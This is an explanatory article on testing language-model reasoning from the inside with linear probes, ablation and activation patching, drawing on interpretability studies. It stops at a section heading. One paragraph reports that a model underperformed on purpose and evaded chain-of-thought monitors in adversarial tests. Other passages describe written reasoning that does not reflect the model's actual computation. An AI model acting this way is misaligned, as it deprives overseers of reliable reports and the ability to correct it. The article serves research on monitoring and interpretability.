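# Testing how language models reason from the inside: what probes and causal interventions must show to explain reasoning failures

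## What an internal test of reasoning tries to establish

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the trained network uses to add two numbers or follow an argument, and nobody can read those rules directly from its billions of parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work them out by studying what happens inside the network as it produces its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work in the 1980s on how a network can spread a concept across many units. One use of mechanistic interpretability is to find out why a model's reasoning goes wrong.

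### A failure, and what its score leaves open

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) give a clean example of such a failure in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 language models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out in the prompt, so the models had nothing to plan and no rule to discover. Each procedure starts from two numbers, x and y. For example, one procedure computes S3 = x + y, S4 = S3 − y, S5 = S4 ÷ y, S6 = S5 × S3 and S7 = S6 − S4, then returns S7. With x = 6 and y = 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and finally 12. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time on 5-step procedures and 20% of the time on 95-step procedures that used the same four operations.

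The accuracy score combines several kinds of failure. The models may lose track of intermediate values, which would fit the further drop of about 24 points in average accuracy when steps could draw on values from up to seven steps back, and not just the latest ones. But the share of outputs with any readable answer also fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, so some of the failures are missing answers. Many outputs worked through fewer steps than the procedure contained. Multiplication produced results beyond 10 to the power of 190, and the scoring required a match to three decimal places, so a model could follow every instruction and still get the digits wrong. A small risk of error at each step would also lower accuracy as steps accumulate. Panda and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

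Models also fail on harder problems when they can do each step on its own. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 such problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. When it was released, GPT 5.2 had the best score, solving 9.8% of the problems. Newer models have since replaced GPT 5.2.

Failures need not come from the length of the chain, though. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C", and most stayed close to perfect at 128 steps. When a premise contradicted the chain, the benchmark accepted only "Indeterminate", and the models with ordinary instruction training scored essentially zero. But the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. Every chain without a contradiction also has "True" as its right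 answer, so a model that always replied "True" would get full marks on those chains and nothing on the contradictory ones. The instruction-tuned models may well have followed the chains, but their scores are also consistent with answering "True" every time.

### What there is to look at inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

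Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For example, at the step that computes S7, a head could fetch the value of S6 from the position where it appeared. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer. Since every written token becomes input for the next run, the chain of thought also works as a scratchpad, and the value of S3 can be stored in the text as well as in the vectors.

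An activation is the vector a model holds at a given layer and token position while it processes text. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record every activation exactly, which is a luxury that neuroscientists do not have. What the numbers mean is the hard part, and researchers have three basic ways of finding out:

- They can read an activation. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a chosen quantity, such as the value of S3, from activations recorded on many prompts.
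- They can remove something. In an ablation, the researcher blocks a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and measures what changes.
- They can replace an activation. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the matching place in the other, and lets the rest of the computation carry on from there.

### Four questions that run together

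Explanations of reasoning failures usually mix up four questions: whether the model can do the task, whether it represents some intermediate variable, whether it uses that variable, and whether it runs a proposed algorithm. An intermediate variable is a quantity that the proposed algorithm computes on the way to the answer, like S3 in the procedure above. The arithmetic example is small enough to show how much the answers to these four questions can differ.

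A model could get that procedure right for every pair of inputs and still never compute S3. Adding y and then subtracting it gives back x, so S4 is x. S5 is then x/y, S6 is (x/y)(x + y), and S7 is x²/y. With 6 and 3 that is 36/3, or 12, the same answer as before. A model that had learned this formula would give the right answer on every valid input without computing the sum, so testing answers alone could not distinguish it from a model that follows the steps.

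Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to read the sum x + y from a model's activations, and the probe outputs the expected 9. This is evidence about what the activations contain, but the model may not have computed the sum. If the activations hold x and y in a suitable form, the probe can add them itself. Work on probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and Barez and colleagues stress that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding it there.

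Even if the model computes the sum, it may not use it to produce the answer. To test this, the researcher has to change the sum and see whether the answer changes. The test can provide stronger evidence if the researcher predicts the exact new answer. Suppose a second run has x = 5 and y = 7, so the sum is 12, and the researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds this sum into the run with 6 and 3. If the model follows the written steps, the remaining values become 9, 3, 36 and 27. If it uses the shortcut formula, which doesn't involve the sum, the answer stays at 12. An answer of 27 would be hard to explain any other way, because it is not the right answer to either prompt (the second prompt's own answer is 25/7, about 3.57). One such result would still be weak evidence that the model follows the whole algorithm. The other intermediate values would have to pass the same kind of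 test on many inputs, since a model might follow the steps for some numbers and take a shortcut for others.

Even if all of this holds on problems the model solves, explaining a failure also requires showing what differs on the problems it gets wrong. The model may never have computed the sum, may have computed it incorrectly, or may have computed it correctly but did not use it.

### Which evidence supports which claim

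Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should keep such claims apart by stating their findings in the language of causal inference. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three ascending rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

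On the rung of association, a researcher only observes. She collects prompts that the model refused and prompts it complied with, and tests whether some internal representation h helps predict the outcome y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because some property of the request that earlier layers picked up could shape both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues would not even say on this evidence that the model "represents" refusal there. Many researchers do use the word for a successful probe, but they should mean only that the information can be decoded from the activations.

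Intervention means setting h to a chosen value h′ and letting the rest of the computation run. In Pearl's notation, the resulting distribution of outputs is p(y | do(h := h′)). If refusals become more or less frequent, changing the activations at this point changes refusal under the conditions of the experiment. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result supports no stronger claim. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways might have the same effect, or that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get around a model's refusals.

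A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made a language model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that succeeded. The answer covers only that run. To extend it to other prompts, a researcher needs a causal model of how the language model's parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as very hard to verify. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without a change and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo. But the comparison doesn't show exactly what the change did inside the network. Later layers may compensate for a missing component. A patched activation may carry more than the one quantity the researcher had in mind, or may put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt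 would produce. The output then reflects the whole procedure, so the result can't be attributed to the one variable the claim is about. This difficulty is narrower than being unable to observe the counterfactual at all, and careful experiments can reduce it.

An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is how well a decoder can recover a value from the activations, while a patching experiment's is how much the output changes after a particular replacement of activations. The two experiments can therefore give different results for the same layer and concept without contradicting each other.

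*Identifiability* is whether the available evidence is enough to single out one explanation. Several explanations may agree on everything the researcher has observed; Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class. The step-by-step procedure and the formula x²/y form an equivalence class if the researcher looks only at the model's answers, however many she collects. The patching experiment with the sum can distinguish them because the two explanations predict different numbers there. What a researcher can identify therefore depends on what she can do to the model as well as on how much data she has.

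Mismatches between claims and methods seem to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported. This does not mean that half the findings are wrong. Researchers use verbs like "encodes" partly out of habit, and the count depends on a judgment about how much each verb asserts. An explanation of why reasoning failed is a causal claim, and a method's usefulness alone does not establish it, although some researchers consider an internal method adequate if it is useful on a task that matters.

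### Why the written reasoning does not settle it

If a model writes out its steps, reading them is often enough to find the first mistake in the text. The steps are a less reliable guide to the computation behind the text, because the chain of thought is itself output. A written "S3 = 9" shows that the model produced those tokens, but not how it arrived at the 9 or whether the final answer depends on it.

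Models can also solve some problems without writing out any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output formats that prevented any reasoning text before the answer. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes with pencil, paper and calculator. A five-step procedure with small numbers probably takes a person less time than that. The estimate is rough, partly because another language model supplied the human times for some benchmarks, and Ward and colleagues present it as a lower bound on what models could work out unseen. They do not claim that current models hide their reasoning. But this ability makes a model's answers harder to explain, because the model may not have needed the steps it wrote.

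OpenAI uses automated monitors that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring was less effective than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In some tests, it underperformed on purpose without the monitors detecting it. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The evidence also concerns misconduct and does little to show whether a model's written arithmetic matches its internal arithmetic. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

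### What to ask of each test

Internal tests of reasoning use very different methods, but three questions are worth asking about each: what it measures, what else could produce the same result, and what a stronger test would have to show. The answer to the third should include the result that would count against the explanation, because an explanation that fits every possible outcome has not really been tested.

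The probe that reads 9 from the arithmetic model measures whether a reader can recover the sum from the activations. The probe could also read 9 if the model merely stored 6 and 3 side by side. A stronger test would change the sum to 12 and check whether the final answer becomes 27. An answer that stayed at 12 would count against the step-by-step account, provided the researcher had changed every place where the model might keep the sum.

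## Linear probes: when an intermediate result can be read out but is not used

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If the activation a has d entries, the probe's estimate of some quantity f is

f̂ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b,

or wᵀa + b for short. For training, a researcher labels activations from one layer and token position with the true value of f, and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors. For categories, such as whether a column of digits produces a carry, researchers fit a logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

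The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out from training. The score is usually accuracy for categories and R² for numbers. R² equals 1 − Σ(f − f̂)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f̄ is the mean of f. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse than that.

Training and testing a linear probe does not involve the model's answers. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this among the main limitations of probing.

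### A perfect probe on a unit that does nothing

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network adds three digits i, j and k, and has three hidden units:

- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k

The output is 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the network outputs 6.

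A probe on h₁ reads i + j correctly on every input, and a probe on h₃ does the same for k. But the output weight on h₁ is zero, so the network does not compute its answer by adding the first two numbers and then the third, as the probe results might suggest. If a researcher replaces the 3 in h₁ with 9, the value h₁ takes for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the network still outputs 6. If it added in two stages, it would output 9 + 3, or 12.

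A better probe can't fix this, since the probe is already perfect. The probe isn't doing the addition itself either, because h₁ contains the sum, but h₁ has no effect on the network's output. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights to prove that this can happen, so the example doesn't show how often trained networks contain such units.

### What the standard controls rule out

Most controls for probes address a different worry, that a high score reflects the probe or the data rather than the model.

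A probe with many weights may simply memorise which label goes with which input. Belinkov describes a test for this that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label, kept that label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity.

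Geiger and colleagues ran this control on BERT, an early transformer language model, after training it to judge how two sentences relate logically. Probes for the relation between two matching words, such as two nouns, were close to 100% accurate at nearly every position. They were selective only in the last few layers, so in the earlier layers they may well have memorised the word pairs. But selectivity is an imperfect measure because it depends partly on how many different inputs the data contain. Words like "every" and "no" form so few pairs that their random labels are easy to learn, and selectivity comes out near zero. Whole phrases form so many combinations that the control task is nearly impossible.

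Another control repeats the probing on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Even random weights combine the inputs, and a probe can often pick out a useful combination. If the probe scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the architecture and input encoding are enough to explain the result.

The researcher can also predict the quantity directly from the numbers in the prompt, without the network, to test whether the target merely correlates with the inputs. In the adding network, a linear function of the raw inputs predicts i + j perfectly, so a successful probe for i + j is no evidence of anything the network does. But the raw inputs also predict i + j + k perfectly, and the network does use that total. A probe that fails this control is therefore uninformative, and the network may or may not use the quantity.

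Another useful check is to probe where the result is not expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports that probes for a first difference, the gap between neighbouring numbers in a sequence, had a negative R² at the token position of the final number. The difference was therefore probably not readable everywhere in the prompt.

The last control limits the probe's complexity so that the probe can't compute the intermediate result itself. A linear probe can't multiply two stored numbers, but it can add them, so restricting probes to linear ones doesn't help when the intermediate variable is a sum. Voita and Titov instead measure the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its errors. Pimentel and colleagues, by contrast,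 argue that anyone who wants to know how much information an activation holds should use the most powerful probe available. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to estimate. For a claim about a model's reasoning steps, the simpler probe is safer, since nobody doubts that the information needed for the answer is somewhere in the activations.

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read out information that is useless for the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still learn the property from the models' activations.

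### Erasing a property to see whether the model needs it

A researcher can test more directly whether the model uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the answers get worse. If v is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, she replaces each activation a with a − (vᵀa)v, so that the probe gives the same output for every activation. She then trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this approach amnesic probing in 2021. For a fair comparison, she separately removes the same number of random directions, because almost any large deletion will do some harm.

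The adding network shows how repeated erasure can mislead. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, its units hold (3, 6, 3). Removing the direction of the first unit gives (0, 6, 3) and the output stays at 6, which correctly shows that the output does not depend on that unit. But a second probe can still recover i + j by subtracting the third unit from the second. Removing that direction gives (0, 4.5, 4.5) and changes the output to 4.5. The remaining values still correlate with i + j, so the next round deletes them too, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. The network adds all three numbers at once, and its output fails because the erasure destroyed k along with i + j. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network relies on i + j as an intermediate result.

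If the researcher stops erasing directions early, the property may survive in another form, but if she continues, she removes things the model needs for other reasons. Linear erasure also leaves behind any information that only a non-linear function can recover, and the later layers of a transformer are non-linear, so they may still use it. Like patching, erasure can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Even a clear drop in accuracy shows only that something in the deleted directions mattered, whereas if the researcher replaces the intermediate result with a different value, she can predict the exact wrong answer the model should give.

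### Decodable steps that the answer does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probes with causal tests on a task that has a known formula. They trained small transformers to report the digit at position D when the number N is written in base B, counting positions from zero at the right-hand end. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. Take N = 255 and B = 16. For D = 1, B^D is 16 and 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. For D = 2, B^D is 256, the quotient is just under 1 and rounds down to 0, and the answer is 00, because the networks always write two decimal digits.

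N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that did not appear together in training.

The probes seemed to find the formula. At the token that gives the value of D, a linear probe could read B^D at layer 0 and the quotient a little later, with the best score at layer 2. The final answer was easiest to read near the end of the network, at the positions that write the digits. Two baselines put these scores in context:

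| Quantity | Best probe R² | R² from raw N, B and D | Largest share of the gap between untrained R² and 1 that training closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98.0% |
| N / B^D, rounded or not | 0.96 | 0.50 | 32.8% |
| Final answer | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89.1% |

The raw inputs account for only part of the probes' success. The untrained networks are a bigger problem for the formula, because probes could read some of the intermediates from them nearly as well as after training. Training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap for the quotient, at layer 6.

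Darade and Thorat report no random-label control, and their probes could have memorised some of the data. The probing examples for each network covered only ten bases, so there were at most 100 combinations of B and D, and at most 100 values of B^D. Because Darade and Thorat shuffled the examples before splitting them, the same combinations could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe with 384 weights might score well by learning a lookup table.

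To test causally what the output positions take from the D token, Darade and Thorat first blocked the attention that reads from it, a few layers at a time. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91.04%. When they blocked layer 1 as well, accuracy fell to 35.06%, close to the 32.06% they got by blocking every layer. Blocking only layer 0 had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73.08%. The output positions thus depend mostly on what they read from the D token in early layers, before the quotient is easiest to decode. This at best suggests that the model does not use the quotient, because probes could already decode it quite well in those layers.

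Their patching experiment is much harder to explain away. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one prompt, but had its output positions read the D token's contents from a second prompt, the donor, by swapping the key and value vectors that attention heads read. Suppose the original prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, so the answer is 15. If the donor differs only in having N = 100, its rounded quotient is 6, so an output that relied on the quotient should change to 06. If the donor instead differs only in having base 10, an output that took B^D from the D token should change to 9, because the network would divide 255 by 10, round down to 25 and take the remainder after division by 16.

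Patching all the layers at once from donors that differed only in N or only in B left the original answer unchanged 100% of the time. When the donor differed only in D, the networks gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. Patching layer 1 alone lowered this to 67.63%, with the three networks ranging from about 43% to 81%, so some information about D also arrives through other layers.

The output positions get the value of D from the D token. A probe can also read the quotient from the same activations, but the quotient there has no effect on the answer. It also could not easily have reached the output by a route that the patching missed. The D token is the last part of the prompt before the output begins, and this kind of transformer passes information only forwards, so only the output positions could have got the quotient from there.

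To find out where N, B and D come together, Darade and Thorat searched for a circuit, a small set of attention connections that would be enough for the task. They worked backwards from the output and kept the connections whose removal hurt accuracy. With about 20% of the candidate connections, the resulting circuits reached 93.40% accuracy, a loss of about six points. N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes appeared in all three networks. The search doesn't rule out other circuits that would work equally well.

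We don't know how the output positions turn the three inputs into a digit, and they might even use the formula. The patching rules out only a narrower account, in which the network computes the quotient at the D token and passes it to later positions. The networks are also tiny and were trained only on this task. They show that decodable steps can be irrelevant to the answer even when the formula is known and the model is almost never wrong, but they don't show how often that happens in large language models.

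Researchers have mostly run only the first half of this comparison on language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to recover the carries in arithmetic problems, but explicitly does not treat the decoded directions as causal. No single probe reliably recovered the eventual result digit, either at the end of the prompt or two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning. The model may not have worked out the digit by those points, or may have held it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

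### Why a perfect probe can fail on a new combination

A linear probe might miss information because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This is possible if only a few concepts are active at a time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition can also make a probe look better than it is, because the probe may work only for the combinations of concepts in its training data.

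Their simplest case has three concepts with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, at most two of them active at once, and activations with two entries. Suppose the activation is z₁ × (2, 0) + z₂ × (−½, √3/2) + z₃ × (−½, −√3/2), and the probe should detect whether z₁ is above one half. In the training data, the first concept appears only with the second, and the second also appears with the third. A linear probe that adds the activation's first entry to its second entry divided by √3, and outputs yes when the sum is above 1, classifies every training example correctly. This sum equals 2z₁ − z₃. The z₃ term causes no training errors because z₃ is zero whenever z₁ is active.

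The probe can fail when the first concept is combined with the third. If z₁ is 0.7 and z₃ is 0.6, for example, the score is 0.8 and the probe wrongly outputs "no". For these angles, the formula derived by Barin-Pacela and colleagues gives 75% accuracy on the new combination, and every error is a false negative. Ordinary held-out examples would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same combinations as the training data.

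In larger simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept some combinations of concepts out of training and compared probes with sparse coding, which runs a new search on each activation for the few concepts that best account for it. On the new combinations, accuracy was 0.83 for the probes and 0.92 for sparse coding. In a setting with 100 concepts, it was 0.68 for the probes and 0.88 for sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders, which replace the search with a trained network, gave no consistent advantage over the probes. Sparse coding must first learn the direction of each concept, and with thousands of concepts it learned the directions badly and did worse than the probes.

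The title overstates the evidence from language models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, sparse coding averaged 95.79% on eight text-classification datasets and linear probes averaged 95.62%. Those tests held out no combinations, because no public benchmark does so for natural text. The risk still matters for studying reasoning failures, because a researcher who trains a probe on problems the model solves, and then uses it to look for the missing step in problems the model gets wrong, may be applying it to combinations that were not in its training data. If the probe finds no correct intermediate value, the model may have failed to compute it, or the probe may have failed to read it.

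### What a stronger probe must show

A probe must first beat every baseline at the same position and layer, including raw inputs, an untrained network and random labels. The quotient probe in the base-digit study beats the raw inputs easily, but its advantage over an untrained network is modest. A probe must also transfer to combinations absent from its training data. For the base-digit networks, that would mean fitting the probe on some pairs of B and D and testing it on others, where each base and each position in the test pairs also appears somewhere in the training pairs.

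The third requirement is a targeted swap, and here the way the researcher fits the probe matters a great deal. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. The model had to continue sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19". For a person born in the 1920s, they replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction v with its value for someone born in, say, the 1980s:

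a_new = a_base + (vᵀa_source − vᵀa_base)v.

If v is the direction the model uses, the swap should move the predicted decade from the twenties towards the eighties. Swapping along the least-squares probe's direction left a mean squared error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights, gave a direction that reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained on the outcomes of swaps did slightly better, at 6.4.

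This happens because of how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is c / (s² + λ/n), where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, λ is the size of the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets a huge weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny or accidental. On Llama, a held-out test would have exposed the problem, because the least-squares probe did worse than the ridge probe on new examples. But in a toy transformer, the least-squares probe decoded held-out data better than the ridge probe, and swaps along its direction still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty using swap results from the same data they used for evaluation, so the success of their ridge probes needs confirming on fresh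 examples.

A failed swap can therefore mean that the model uses the quantity but the probe found the wrong direction. Darade and Thorat also fitted their probes by least squares, but they avoided this problem by swapping everything at the D token that could affect the output. When the swap is that complete, an unchanged answer is strong evidence against an explanation. To support an explanation, the swaps must also have the specific effects it predicts. Replacing a quotient of 15 with 6 should change the answer from 15 to 06, and a swap between two prompts with the same quotient should leave the answer unchanged. If the explanation concerns a reasoning failure, replacing the model's wrong intermediate value with the right one should also correct the answer.

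## Probes along the chain of thought: when does the model settle on an answer?

A researcher can run a probe at every point in a model's written reasoning and record when the probe can first predict the model's final answer. If it can do so after a tenth of the text, the rest may have contributed nothing to the answer. When the answer is wrong, the cause may therefore come before the step that looks like the mistake.

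An early readout is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that models do most of their reasoning in their activations, but still treats a probe result as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports it.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, multiple-choice questions with four options. They then tried to predict the letter each model would eventually choose, right or wrong, from the reasoning text up to a given point. They compared three predictors:

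- A probe reads the activations. A linear probe on a single token's activation was right only 31.85% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, barely above chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted combination. It averaged 87.98% over all positions in held-out responses, while the same kind of probe trained on random labels got 28.24%.
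- For a forced answer, the researchers cut the reasoning off, insert the start of an answer, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters.
- A monitor reads only the text. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, sees the question and the reasoning so far, and either names the letter the text is leading to or replies that it can't tell yet.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones were the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond.

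### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never dropped below that. One of these responses was to a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

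On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and all three predictors improved gradually. To compare the two benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the course of the text. A value near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

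Even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had some information about the answer when it started reasoning. At that point, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

How early the answer is readable also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Average probe accuracy rose from 55.38% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 73.41% for the largest (32 billion). A small model may have to reason through a question that a large one answers from memory. However, many of the probes on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained badly, so the exact differences in accuracy are doubtful.

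The forced answers show what the model does without the rest of the text, so they are better evidence than the probe's output that some of that text is unnecessary. But a forced answer is what the model outputs when interrupted, and it might have changed if the model had continued. High probe confidence at one point doesn't mean the model has settled either. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the text pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

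Such reversals seem to be uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. They also counted the steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high and 4.5% in the others, but they did not reliably coincide with shifts in that confidence.

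The gap between the probe and the monitor is harder to interpret. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to abstain rather than guess too early, which lowers its early accuracy. A text-only reader allowed to answer the question itself would probably agree with DeepSeek-R1 on most easy questions before reading any of the reasoning. The gap therefore measures how long the text takes to reveal an answer, rather than how much the activations add to what a good reader could predict from the question and the text.

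### The final answer or the next word

A model's activations must favour each word just before the model writes it. Suppose a puzzle asks who owns a key, and the right answer is Mara. If the model writes "Tobin can't have it" along the way, its activations must favour "Tobin" just before that name, whatever the model eventually concludes. They must also favour "Mara" just before her name appears in the conclusion, even if nothing earlier had pointed to her. A probe could therefore predict the final answer well at that point just by detecting the next word.

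Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic puzzle task in which every candidate plays the same role in the prompt, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, a probe predicted it with an accuracy of .182, which is chance. Accuracy rose to .393 four tokens before the answer and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after.

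The main experiment looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in 353 correct responses where it had not yet named the right one. Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. If there are K candidates, guessing gives 1/K for the final answer. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right one would score 1/(K − 1), and Han and colleagues used this stricter baseline. The gap between the two readouts is

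[accuracy on next name − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K].

The probes scored .966 on the next name, against a baseline of .234, and .221 on the final answer, against a baseline of .186. Their margin over the baseline was therefore about .70 larger for the next name than for the final answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was .575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the margin was larger for the next name at every layer tested from 20 upwards.

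The model's activations may have contained some information about the answer despite the probe's low score. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. The signal raised the probe's accuracy to .317 at a tenth of full strength and to .249 at a thirtieth, so the method would have missed a natural signal weaker than that, or one in a different form.

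Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own finding. They fixed the rules before generating the data, though only in an internal record and after two attempts on other models had failed validity checks. They used attention probes like the one in *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B as it answered MMLU questions, at points where the next option letter in the text was not the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by .628, while the probe for the next letter beat its own by only .230. The final answer was readable even before the text had mentioned any option, when the probe beat the baseline by .402. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was clearly not just solving the questions itself.

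The sizes of the two leads are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response and the next letter keeps changing. The model, task, probe and positions also differ from the puzzle experiment, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing each of two models on two tasks, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles.

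The next-word explanation therefore fails for the most striking result in *Reasoning Theater*, that on easy questions a probe can read the answer at the very start of the chain of thought. It is more plausible for late rises in accuracy, such as those on GPQA-Diamond, where the probe may improve partly because the model is about to write its choice. Boppana and colleagues did not run the comparison that would show how much of the improvement this explains.

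### Training a probe on what an activation does

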